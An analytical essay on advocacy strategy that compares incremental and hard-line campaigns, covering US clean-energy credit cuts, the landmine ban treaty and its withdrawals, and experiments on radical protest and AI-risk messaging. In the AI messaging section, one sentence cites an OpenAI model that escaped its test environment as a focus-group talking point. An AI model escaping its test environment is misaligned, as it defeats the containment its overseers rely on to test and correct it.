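| Grants for poor and polluted areas | Environmental justice groups and Green New Deal supporters | Programme repealed; unspent money withdrawn |
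| Charge on methane from oil and gas | Established environmental groups | Delayed until 2034 |
| Required oil and gas leasing | Manchin | Expanded |

Wind and solar projects that begin construction after 4 July 2026 must be running by the end of 2027 to qualify. A developer who starts a large project in December 2026 would have about a year to finish it, which is rarely enough.

The campaign group Evergreen Action points out that most of the benefits had been going to Republican districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the energy credits. Only two House Republicans voted against the final law, so at least 19 of the 21 voted to cut the credits. The huge bill also contained President Trump's tax cuts, which the money saved on clean energy helped to pay for. Those members were apparently unwilling to fight the president and their party to protect factories in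 their districts.

Local benefits did have some effect. Krawczyk reports in *Trump signs ‘Big, Beautiful Bill,’ spelling disaster for clean energy* that Senate negotiations slightly softened the cuts, and Republican senators from Iowa, which gets much of its electricity from wind, were among those who sought later deadlines. But an energy source's political backing seems to have mattered more than its location. Texas has more wind power than any other state, yet wind lost its long-term support. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress’s “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025) found that nuclear and geothermal energy, which many Republicans favor, kept many of their incentives. Congress also expanded a credit for clean fuels, which benefits farmers who grow crops for biofuel.

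Skocpol's proposal was meant to create a broader group of defenders, since nearly every voter would receive a payment and might object to losing it. Canada's experience is discouraging because its consumer carbon tax remained unpopular even though the government returned most of the money to households. A new Liberal prime minister ended the tax and the payments in 2025.

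## The landmine ban treaty and the restrictions it bypassed

Campaigners against landmines in the mid-1990s faced an even stricter rule than the Senate's 60-vote rule, which climate campaigners could not get around in 2010. Any one government could block changes to the existing treaty on mines. Diplomats agreed on modest restrictions under that rule in May 1996. In December 1997, 122 governments signed a total ban that they had negotiated outside that treaty's process.

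Antipersonnel mines explode when a person steps on them or comes close, and they can kill civilians decades after a war. In the mid-1990s the US State Department estimated that landmines killed or maimed more than 26,000 people a year, according to an article for the Institute for Policy Studies by Holly Burkhalter, who coordinated the US Campaign to Ban Landmines.

### The 1996 protocol

The incremental route was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. On 3 May 1996, after more than two years of talks, its 55 members amended its protocol on mines. The United Nations' *Further Restrictions on Anti-Personnel Land-Mines Adopted by Review Conference on Injurious Weapons* (1996) lists the main changes. New mines had to contain at least eight grams of iron to make them detectable. Mines scattered from a distance had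 to destroy themselves within 30 days with 90% reliability, and a backup mechanism had to ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still worked after 120 days. The same limits applied to hand-laid mines outside marked areas. The amended protocol also covered civil wars.

An army that scattered 10,000 mines could therefore leave up to 1,000 of them live after a month and up to ten after four months. Governments could postpone some requirements for older mines by up to nine years, and nobody would independently check whether they complied.

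The protocol met five of the six American aims for the talks listed in a U.S. Senate report, but it lacked the sixth, an effective way to verify compliance. Other governments were less satisfied. Australia welcomed the protocol as a first step towards a global ban, which is the ratchet argument. India's delegate warned that it would legitimise "smart" mines, which switch themselves off, and Mexico's thought it would encourage countries to make expensive mines instead of cheap ones.

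The protocol did affect some governments that have never accepted a ban. Pakistan told the conference that it had ordered an end to production of undetectable mines and frozen a programme for scatterable ones. China promised to stop exporting mines that did not meet the new standards.

### Canada's invitation and the Oslo talks

Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, began the hard-line campaign in October 1992. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) explains that their work in mined countries had convinced them that only a complete ban would solve the problem.

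The campaign first sought a ban within the 1980 convention and failed, because opponents such as India and China could block it. But the number of governments in favour of a total ban rose from 14 to 34 during the seven months of the review conference, and the UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, gave the campaign much of the credit. France and Portugal declared their support on the last day. Canada announced that it would host a meeting of governments that wanted a ban.

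At a meeting in Ottawa in October 1996, 48 governments called for a ban treaty as soon as possible, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines*. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then surprised them by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign one. The Wilson Center notes that American officials felt ambushed and resented the deadline.

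The invitation changed who negotiated, because most of the governments that opposed a ban stayed away or only observed, though they had helped write the 1996 protocol. In Brussels in June 1997, 97 governments signed a declaration promising to pursue a comprehensive ban by the end of the year. Changing the draft at the final talks in Oslo would require a two-thirds majority. In *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*, written that summer, Wurst suggested that this rule might discourage latecomers who wanted major changes.

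The Clinton administration preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a 61-member body that also works by consensus. The administration argued that more than half of the conference's members had not signed the Brussels declaration, and that a treaty without the major producers would leave the main sources of mines untouched. The argument was serious, but the conference had not agreed on an agenda for 1997, and it has never produced a treaty on mines.

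On 18 August the United States decided to join the Oslo talks after all and seek changes, as Leklem, in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*, reported. Burkhalter lists five American demands:

- an exception for Korea
- another for "mixed" systems that combine antitank and antipersonnel mines
- an optional nine-year delay
- an opt-out clause
- a right to sign with reservations

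The United States insisted on all five as a package, and the other governments refused. On 17 September President Clinton announced that he could not sign. In the White House's *Remarks by the President on Land Mines* (1997), he said that American troops needed time to replace their mines, especially in Korea, and had to keep antitank systems that the treaty would ban. The other governments adopted the text the next day. The Acronym Institute reported that the dispute had not substantively changed the draft.

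The treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. Members have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear their land, though they can ask for more time to clear it.

The campaign did make concessions. It worried that some antitank mines were just as dangerous to civilians, but many governments would have walked out if the treaty had covered them. Negotiators had also removed on-site challenge inspections from the draft. The campaign therefore insisted on a total ban on antipersonnel mines but was more flexible about related weapons and enforcement.

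The treaty is a tangible win for hard-line advocacy because it is binding and governments adopted parts of the campaign's own draft. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *CCW Amended Protocol II* attributes the treaty to the failure of talks in 1996 to agree on a ban, and Human Rights Watch (2011) called it a phoenix rising from the ashes of those talks. The weak incremental result evidently helped the hard-liners. But the talks also gave governments an occasion to declare support for a ban, so the campaign might have grown more slowly without them.

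### Results of the ban

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Membership | In force since March 1999; 162 members in late 2026 |
| Enforcement | No inspectorate; governments report every year and the campaign monitors them |
| Stockpiles | 94 members have destroyed more than 55 million mines |
| Production | About 40 of more than 50 past producers have stopped |
| Trade | No confirmed transfer between governments from 1999 until November 2024 |
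| Casualties | At least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025 |

The destroyed stockpiles are the best evidence that the treaty changed what governments do, because members had a legal deadline and most met it. Greece and Ukraine have missed theirs by more than 15 years, and other members have not forced them to comply.

The treaty deserves less credit for the collapse in trade. The United States suspended exports in October 1992, the month the campaign began, and more than 50 countries had done so by mid-1997. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines credits both the wider movement and the stigma the treaty created, but the movement is the more plausible cause because most of the change came before anyone had signed the treaty.

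Casualty figures are harder to interpret. The old estimate of 26,000 a year can't be compared with the campaign's figures, which include only the casualties it can record. The campaign's count fell from roughly 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, then rose again with new wars. The decline had several causes, including the end of Angola's civil war and clearance work that had started before the treaty. In his 1997 speech defending his refusal to sign, Clinton said that casualties had already fallen by 90% in Namibia, where American experts had helped remove mines. He had reason to stress such successes, but the treaty can't have caused a decline that came before it.

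The recent increase is also poor evidence that the ban has failed. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the 2025 casualties partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. But Syria accounted for 587 of the worldwide increase of 650 casualties from 2024 to 2025. A Landmine Monitor researcher quoted in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the Syrian rise to people returning home after the civil war. Syria and Myanmar, which have never joined the treaty, had about half of all recorded casualties in 2025. These totals also include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, which the treaty does not cover.

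### The United States, Russia and China

The United States changed its landmine policy considerably without signing the treaty, and part of that change came before Axworthy's invitation. In May 1996, Clinton gave up mines that stay live indefinitely, except in Korea. After refusing to sign in 1997, he told the Pentagon to find alternatives to its self-destructing mines too. The American stockpile has fallen from about 14 million mines in 1997 to 3 million.

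Because no treaty bound the United States, presidents could reverse these policies. The campaign removed the country from its list of producers in 2014, restored it in 2020 after President Trump loosened the rules, and removed it again in 2022 under President Biden. In November 2024 Biden approved transferring antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, contrary to his own policy.

Russia has changed much less. It has about 26.5 million mines, the world's largest stockpile, and has used them extensively in Ukraine since 2022, including a type it developed long after the treaty. Russia belongs to the 1996 protocol, but neither it nor the treaty prevented this use.

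China is not known to be making antipersonnel mines now, but it has not promised to stop for good. In 2014 it told the campaign that it had fewer than five million. The campaign had previously estimated 110 million. Estimated stockpiles in countries outside the treaty have fallen from 160 million in 1999 to perhaps less than 50 million, but almost all of that drop could come from the new Chinese figure, so it may not show that the treaty influenced those countries.

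### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty. They said the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose weapons. Finland's government announced on 1 April that it would leave too, though it said the country faced no immediate military threat. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), by the mine-clearance charity MAG, describes these as the first withdrawals from the treaty to take effect.

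| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Military advice does not fully explain the decision. Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that the country did not need to withdraw in order to defend itself. Latvia's commander said in January 2024 that far more effective weapons were available, and Finland's armed forces wrote in 2022 that they did not see antipersonnel mines as critical. The commanders may have changed their minds in early 2025, when Europeans had new doubts about American protection. Politicians may also have wanted to show voters and Russia that they would rule nothing out.

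Ukraine could not legally leave the treaty, because a member at war has to stay until the war ends. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not permit either. Ukraine's lawmakers argued that, because of Russia's invasion, circumstances had fundamentally changed since their country joined. The negotiators had written the withdrawal rule for exactly this situation, but it did not stop Ukraine from suspending the treaty.

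Of the 167 countries that have joined the treaty, 162 are still members, but most of them have little reason to fear an invasion. Norway, which borders Russia, has stayed and criticised the withdrawals, so fear of Russia does not always lead a country to leave. An exception for dangerous borders, like the one Clinton wanted for Korea, might have kept the five that left. It would also have let many other governments keep their mines, since most can name a border that worries them.

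The five countries remain bound by the 1996 protocol. Any mines they lay must be detectable and must self-destruct or stay inside marked, monitored areas. The incremental agreement therefore still limits some of the governments that abandoned the total ban.

### Why refusing exceptions worked

Supporters of the ban could refuse the American terms because they did not need the United States to join. When a member clears its minefields, its own people are safer whatever other governments do.

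The ban was also simple. Wurst noted that the draft would easily fit on ten pages, while the Chemical Weapons Convention takes up 172. A government only has to know whether it has any antipersonnel mines, whereas the 1996 protocol requires it to know how often they fail.

Mines had limited military value, too. In 1996, 15 retired American officers, including the Gulf War commander Norman Schwarzkopf, wrote that antipersonnel mines were "not essential". A Red Cross study, endorsed by 55 former military personnel from 19 countries, found no good evidence that they were indispensable. Mines could cost as little as $5 each, so few companies had much to lose. *The Ottawa Process* says Canada chose the goal partly for its practicality. The campaign's success is therefore weaker evidence for hard-line demands about weapons that armies value more.

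Finally, Canada, Norway, Austria and other middle powers were willing to organise and host the talks, and no government had a veto over the text.

A treaty that works only if the leading powers join, such as the agreement on superintelligence that some AI campaigners want, would lose most of these advantages. Middle powers could still draft it, but they could not remove the danger alone. Majority voting can stop a powerful country from weakening a text but can't make the country sign, so each leading power would have a veto in practice. The leading powers would also be less willing to give up something they considered important to their security.

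Middle powers could write a strict treaty anyway and wait for other countries to join. France and China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature, but a wait that long would be of little use if the danger is close.

The rule could stay simple, though rivals would probably want inspections to check for cheating. The Chemical Weapons Convention is so long partly because it provides for inspections. Governments negotiated that total ban by consensus in Geneva, and the United States, Russia and China all joined, but the talks took more than a decade.

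## What studies of many campaigns and experiments have found

The landmine treaty shows that refusing exceptions can work, but one success can't show how often it does. Some researchers have therefore compared dozens of campaigns. Others have asked members of the public for their opinions of invented protest groups. Most of this research is about radical tactics, such as blocking roads, and most of it measures opinion or donations. AI safety advocates need different evidence, because their hard-line groups mostly make large demands in polite meetings and want laws.

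### Comparisons of real campaigns

In the classic comparison, *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson sampled 53 American groups that challenged people in power between 1800 and 1945. He used historical records to judge whether opponents came to accept each group and whether its supporters gained anything new. About half of the groups gained something. Groups that wanted to remove or replace their opponents rarely gained anything, but those that used strikes, boycotts or even violence often did well.

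Fifty-three groups is a small sample for comparing so many characteristics, and later researchers interpreted the same data differently. Homer Steedly and John Foley (1979) also found that groups seeking to displace their opponents did badly, and that limited goals, allies and internal unity helped. Jack Goldstone (1980) argued that among groups that did not seek displacement, organisation and tactics explained very little of their success, and that they tended to win during national crises. Goldstone's account fits the AI record of 2026, when officials responded more to alarming models and security breaches than they had to either kind of advocacy. Licensing would not displace AI companies in Gamson's sense, because they would keep operating, but a permanent ban on superintelligence comes closer to displacing them.

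The 98 lobbying issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed are a better guide to modern Washington. Policy had not changed on most of them after four years, but when it did change, the change was more often large than modest. This is some evidence against expecting steady progress through small steps, but only weak support for hard-liners, because Baumgartner and colleagues did not sort advocates by whether they would accept less than they asked for. They also judged the size of a change against existing policy on the same issue, so a large change to a narrow rule could still be a small request.

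Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven major civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022), a magazine sympathetic to protest. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, reports that he found white donors gave more to moderate organisations such as the NAACP as radical ones became prominent. But this evidence covers only one movement in one period, and donors may also have been responding to riots, new laws or growing sympathy for the cause.

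Voters may have reacted differently from donors. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Omar Wasow that linked violent protests to a shift in public debate from civil rights to "social control", and to more white votes for Republicans. Both findings could be correct, since fear of unrest may lead foundations to give the NAACP more money and, in the same year, lead some voters to switch parties.

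Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared 106 mass nonviolent campaigns, most of which wanted to bring down a government or win independence. They found that an armed group fighting for the same cause had no significant effect on success overall, though such groups could have helped in some countries and hurt in others. Armed rebellion is also very different from anything AI advocates do. Their warning that earlier work on radical flanks "tends to reflect biases of case selection and context" is more widely useful.

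### Protests and dam licences

Grandy and Hiatt (2023), in *The Radical Flank Revisited*, came closer to measuring influence on policy because they studied regulators' decisions. They collected 778 applications to license American hydroelectric plants from 1987 to 2019. Environmental groups fought many of the plants by filing formal objections, which Grandy and Hiatt count as moderate, or by protesting, which they count as radical. About 12% of applications met both at some point. By the end of the study, regulators had approved 88% of the applications and only 5% had been withdrawn or rejected, so opponents could mainly win delays.

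Across the whole sample, combining protests with objections made no clear difference to how long companies waited. Grandy and Hiatt also divided the applications by how much freedom state regulators had, which they measured with an index of state laws that protect property owners from regulation. The more of these laws a state has, the fewer choices its regulators have.

In states where regulators had a lot of freedom, combining protests with formal objections was associated with a 90% longer wait for a license, or about 1,526 days on top of the average of 1,695. Where regulators had little freedom, the combination was associated with a 33% shorter wait, or about 560 fewer days. Formal objections alone slowed licensing in these more restricted states, so adding protests seems to have undone their effect.

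Grandy and Hiatt argue that officials with a lot of freedom make concessions to moderates to end the controversy, because they have to answer for their decisions. Officials with little freedom can blame the legislators who wrote the rules, and the legislators can dismiss the whole movement as extremists. The waiting times fit this account, but Grandy and Hiatt did not observe how legislators reacted.

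Protesters may also choose to fight the most damaging plants, which regulators would have delayed anyway. This choice can't easily explain the faster approvals, but the evidence for those comes from few cases. Only 187 applications were in the low-freedom group, and if 12% of them met both protests and objections, that is about 22 applications. Grandy and Hiatt got a similar pattern when they measured freedom by the number of state agencies involved, which is somewhat reassuring.

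If the pattern holds for AI, protests would help more when an agency with broad powers is making a decision than when Congress is writing the law that creates the agency. Dam opponents also had an easier task than most AI advocates, because delay was a success for them. The safety groups that fought preemption were in a similar position, but a group seeking a licensing law is not.

### Experiments on radical tactics

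Researchers who study real campaigns can't easily tell whether radicals helped the moderates or just appeared at a favourable time. In experiments, researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who hears about the radicals. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group and then about a moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. The researchers varied the first group's tactics and, separately, its demands.

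In the experiment on climate change, the radical tactics were damaging the property of fossil fuel companies and throwing stones and bottles at their employees' cars. People who read about these tactics rated their support for the moderate group at 73.2 out of 100 on average, compared with 69.3 for those who read about peaceful marches and teach-ins. They also saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more.

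Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of people's answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The figures from Simpson and colleagues give a d of about 0.14 for both their climate experiment and their animal rights experiment. The radical group lost much more support than the moderates gained. Support for wider aims, such as climate policy, did not fall.

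Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours this result, because people who read about two groups in quick succession are likely to notice the contrast. In real politics, someone might hear about the radicals, meet the moderates months later, and remember only that the movement seemed extreme. Opponents could also persuade people that the two groups are the same, which could remove the benefit or turn it into harm. MP set a similar condition for AI safety, where outsiders may not be able to tell the moderates from the radicals.

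Dasch and colleagues got mixed results from two experiments with fictitious newspaper articles. In the first, 485 British participants read about a campaign for greener food at a university. Support for a peaceful group rose from 3.36 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.50) when the other group in the article harassed people and injured a security guard. In the second, 455 Americans read about a campaign against fracking. The peaceful group's gain was only 0.16, which could be chance, while the violent group lost support when the article contrasted it with a peaceful one.

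In *Replication of The Radical Flank*, Kane (2025) repeated the university study with 127 people and found almost no effect (d = 0.03). Because the sample was so small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4. The replication casts doubt on the original 0.50 but is compatible with the much smaller effect Simpson and colleagues found. Kane's participants were also American rather than British, and fewer of them were conservative.

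The largest experiment is the least encouraging for radicals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment in which a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens each saw one of four protests, ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the protesting group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The more extreme the protest, the larger the loss, and moderates did not benefit.

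Earlier American experiments had similar results. *Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. Actions such as blocking highways reduced support for the movement in all six and for its central cause in five. Climate protests may sometimes be an exception. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) describes an experiment in which extreme protests made participants like the protesters less but increased the participants' concern about climate change and their intention to act.

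In a critique of Feinberg and colleagues, James Ozden, the founder of Social Change Lab, points out that every participant has to read about a protest, whether it is extreme or peaceful. Outside the laboratory, most people never hear about a peaceful march. A road blockade may lose some support with each person who sees it and still help the cause more than a march would, because far more people see it. This objection applies to all of these experiments. It is fair for obscure issues but weaker for AI in late 2026, when the subject is already in the news every day.

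### Surveys around real protests

In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted an end to new oil and gas licences, spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey the same people before and after the protests; 1,415 people answered both surveys. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

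Support for climate policies rose too, but it rose no more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil than among others. Greater awareness was associated with slightly lower support, though this could be chance. Social Change Lab attributes the overall rise to COP27, a United Nations climate conference held during the same two weeks. The conference could also explain some of the gain for Friends of the Earth, and the study had no comparison group of people who had missed the protests.

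The questionnaire may also have created some of the effect by asking people about a radical and a moderate group side by side. *Protest movements*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such surveys are very vulnerable to people giving the answers they think researchers want.

Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) presents the survey result as two million additional supporters for Friends of the Earth. The fund pays for disruptive protest and has also given money to Social Change Lab, according to Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The funding doesn't make the survey wrong, and *Nature Sustainability* published it in 2024. But the two million figure is the gain of about three percentage points multiplied by the population, so it is equally uncertain.

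*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, by Vandeweerdt and a co-author, avoided some of these problems by using a randomized test of real news coverage. In the experiment, 2,573 people each read one of 100 British articles about disruptive environmental protests, while 649 others read none. Readers were more likely than those who read none to name the environment as a top national problem. Average support for three environmental policies rose by 3% from a baseline of 47%, but the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5% from 54%. Nobody knows how long the effect of a single article lasts, or whether effects add up over hundreds of articles.

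| Study | Participants | Effect on moderates' support | Effect on support for the cause or policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Six experiments | Not tested | Fell in five of six |
| Simpson and colleagues | 2,772 | Small rise | No drop |
| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | 485 | Rise | Not tested |
| Dasch and colleagues, United States | 455 | No clear change | Not tested |
| Kane | 127 | No change | Not tested |
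| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001 | No change | Fell |
| Social Change Lab | 1,415 | Small rise | Rose, probably because of COP27 |
| Vandeweerdt | 3,222 | Not tested | Small rise |

Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests, saying it had won its demand for no new North Sea licences. None of these surveys can show whether the protests helped bring about that policy.

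### Radical demands and large first requests

Simpson and colleagues tested demands separately from tactics, which makes their experiments especially relevant to AI. In the climate experiment, participants read about one group that wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. The extreme demand changed average support for a second, moderate group by about half a point out of 100, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the animal rights experiment, people identified slightly more with the moderates after reading about a radical demand, but did not support them more.

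Radical demands reduced support for the group that made them. Support for the animal rights group averaged 4.46 when it wanted better conditions on farms and 2.53 when it wanted people to stop eating animals. Radical tactics reduced its support by only about half as much. A group that politely asks for a ban on superintelligence might therefore lose public support without helping its moderate allies.

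Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public pays more attention to what activists do than to what they demand. Politicians may pay more attention to the demands, because they have to vote on them. *Centrist by Comparison* (Gabor Simonovits, 2017) gives some reason to expect that extreme demands can help moderate ones. In its survey experiments, adding a more extreme option made a nearby position look more centrist, which is the effect people hope for when they try to move the Overton window. But a legislator who sees an audit bill as more centrist may still have other reasons to vote against it.

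Advocates can also make both the large and the small request themselves. In a 1975 experiment, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to spend two hours a week for at least two years as unpaid counsellors to young offenders. Everyone refused. The researchers then asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and half agreed. When the zoo trip was the only request, 17% agreed. Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 and also found that making the large request first increased agreement to the small one.

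The technique works much like a concession in bargaining, in that the requester gives up the two-year request and the student feels some pressure to concede something too. In a follow-up experiment, Cialdini and colleagues found no benefit when a different person made the smaller request. This counts against using the original finding to defend a radical flank, in which one group demands a ban and another asks for audits. The original finding fits Scott Wiener better, since he introduced both SB 1047 and SB 53, but several months passed between the veto and the new bill, and Newsom had much more to consider than the students did.

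The effect also seems stronger on promises than on actions. In 2012, Thomas Feeley and colleagues reviewed 35 years of these experiments and found that a large first request made people more likely to say yes, but not reliably more likely to do what they had agreed to. In lobbying, a senator can similarly praise a modest bill but never co-sponsor it.

Large opening demands can also end a negotiation. Higher first offers generally lead to higher final prices in bargaining experiments, partly because of anchoring. But Martin Schweinsberg and colleagues (2012) found that extreme offers offended some people and made them more likely to walk away. Legislators can walk away easily, because they can usually take no action on AI without breaking any law or promise.

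### Tests of AI messages

Researchers have recently begun to test how the public responds to different warnings about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that job losses and harm to children motivated them most and existential risk least. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) reports a similar result from Social Change Lab's March 2026 trial of 3,467 British adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation during the trial.

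The researchers varied the danger described to people rather than the policy, so these results do not show that hard-line demands put people off. A group can, for example, warn about extinction and ask only for incident reports. The results also come from members of the public rather than politicians. ControlAI persuaded more than 100 British politicians to sign its statement by talking to them privately about extinction, although nobody knows how many would have signed after a meeting about jobs.

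Advocates can start with familiar harms and still talk about catastrophe. The consultancy Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and privacy, then discussing the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and then future catastrophes. Engagious reports that this story worked with men and women on both the left and the right. Focus groups can show which wording people like, but not whether they will later call a senator.

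In the experiment with subjects most like congressional offices, researchers working with an AI think-tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices and tracked who clicked on links or signed up for a webinar. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information and some only described the organisation. The researchers also varied whether the emails stressed economic competition or ethical harm. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that stories engaged offices as much as expert information did, and that ethical harm engaged offices of both parties as much as competition did.

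This finding is useful to anyone writing to a legislator, but a click shows attention at most, and the emails did not ask for a policy. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned legislators' staff to receive either a radical or a moderate request about AI.

Public pressure may also reach politicians in a form campaigners didn't intend. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, the policy researcher Daniel Schiff used text analysis to compare how the public and federal policymakers talked about AI over time. Policymakers tended to pay attention to AI after the public did, but public concern about ethics did not have the same effect. Policymakers took up ethical questions only after the public had discussed AI's economic effects. Timing alone can't prove influence, since the same news could have reached voters first and politicians later.

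### What a small effect could mean in Washington

If protests by a radical AI group increased support for moderate groups as much as radical tactics did in the climate experiment (d = 0.14), a random person who had heard about the protests would have about a 54% chance of being more supportive than a random person who had not. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

A shift of this size would rarely change a vote in Congress by itself. A proposal to expand background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate in 2013 despite overwhelming public support, so a few more points of support would hardly have helped.

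Simpson and colleagues asked participants in the climate experiment whether they would attend a moderate group's event or sign its petition. Radical tactics raised the average answer from 48.9 to 53.1 out of 100. A small average effect like this could be more valuable if it came from a few people who became very active. Willingness to act is a better measure than general approval, but people often say they will attend events and then don't.

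Effects on legislators could also be much larger than effects on the public, in either direction. A committee chair can stop a bill alone after deciding that AI safety groups are unserious, or revive one because they want a respectable alternative to a ban. Surveys of the public don't measure either reaction, so they can't show whether Yudkowsky's article on air strikes did more harm or good in Congress.

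An experiment on legislators could come closer to measuring policy influence. Researchers could ask some offices for a ban and then for audits, ask others only for audits, and count how many agreed to a meeting or co-sponsored a bill. Congress is too small for this, because an 80% chance of detecting an effect size (d) of 0.14 would require about 1,600 offices, and Congress has 535 voting members. The 50 state legislatures have more than 7,000 members, which is enough.
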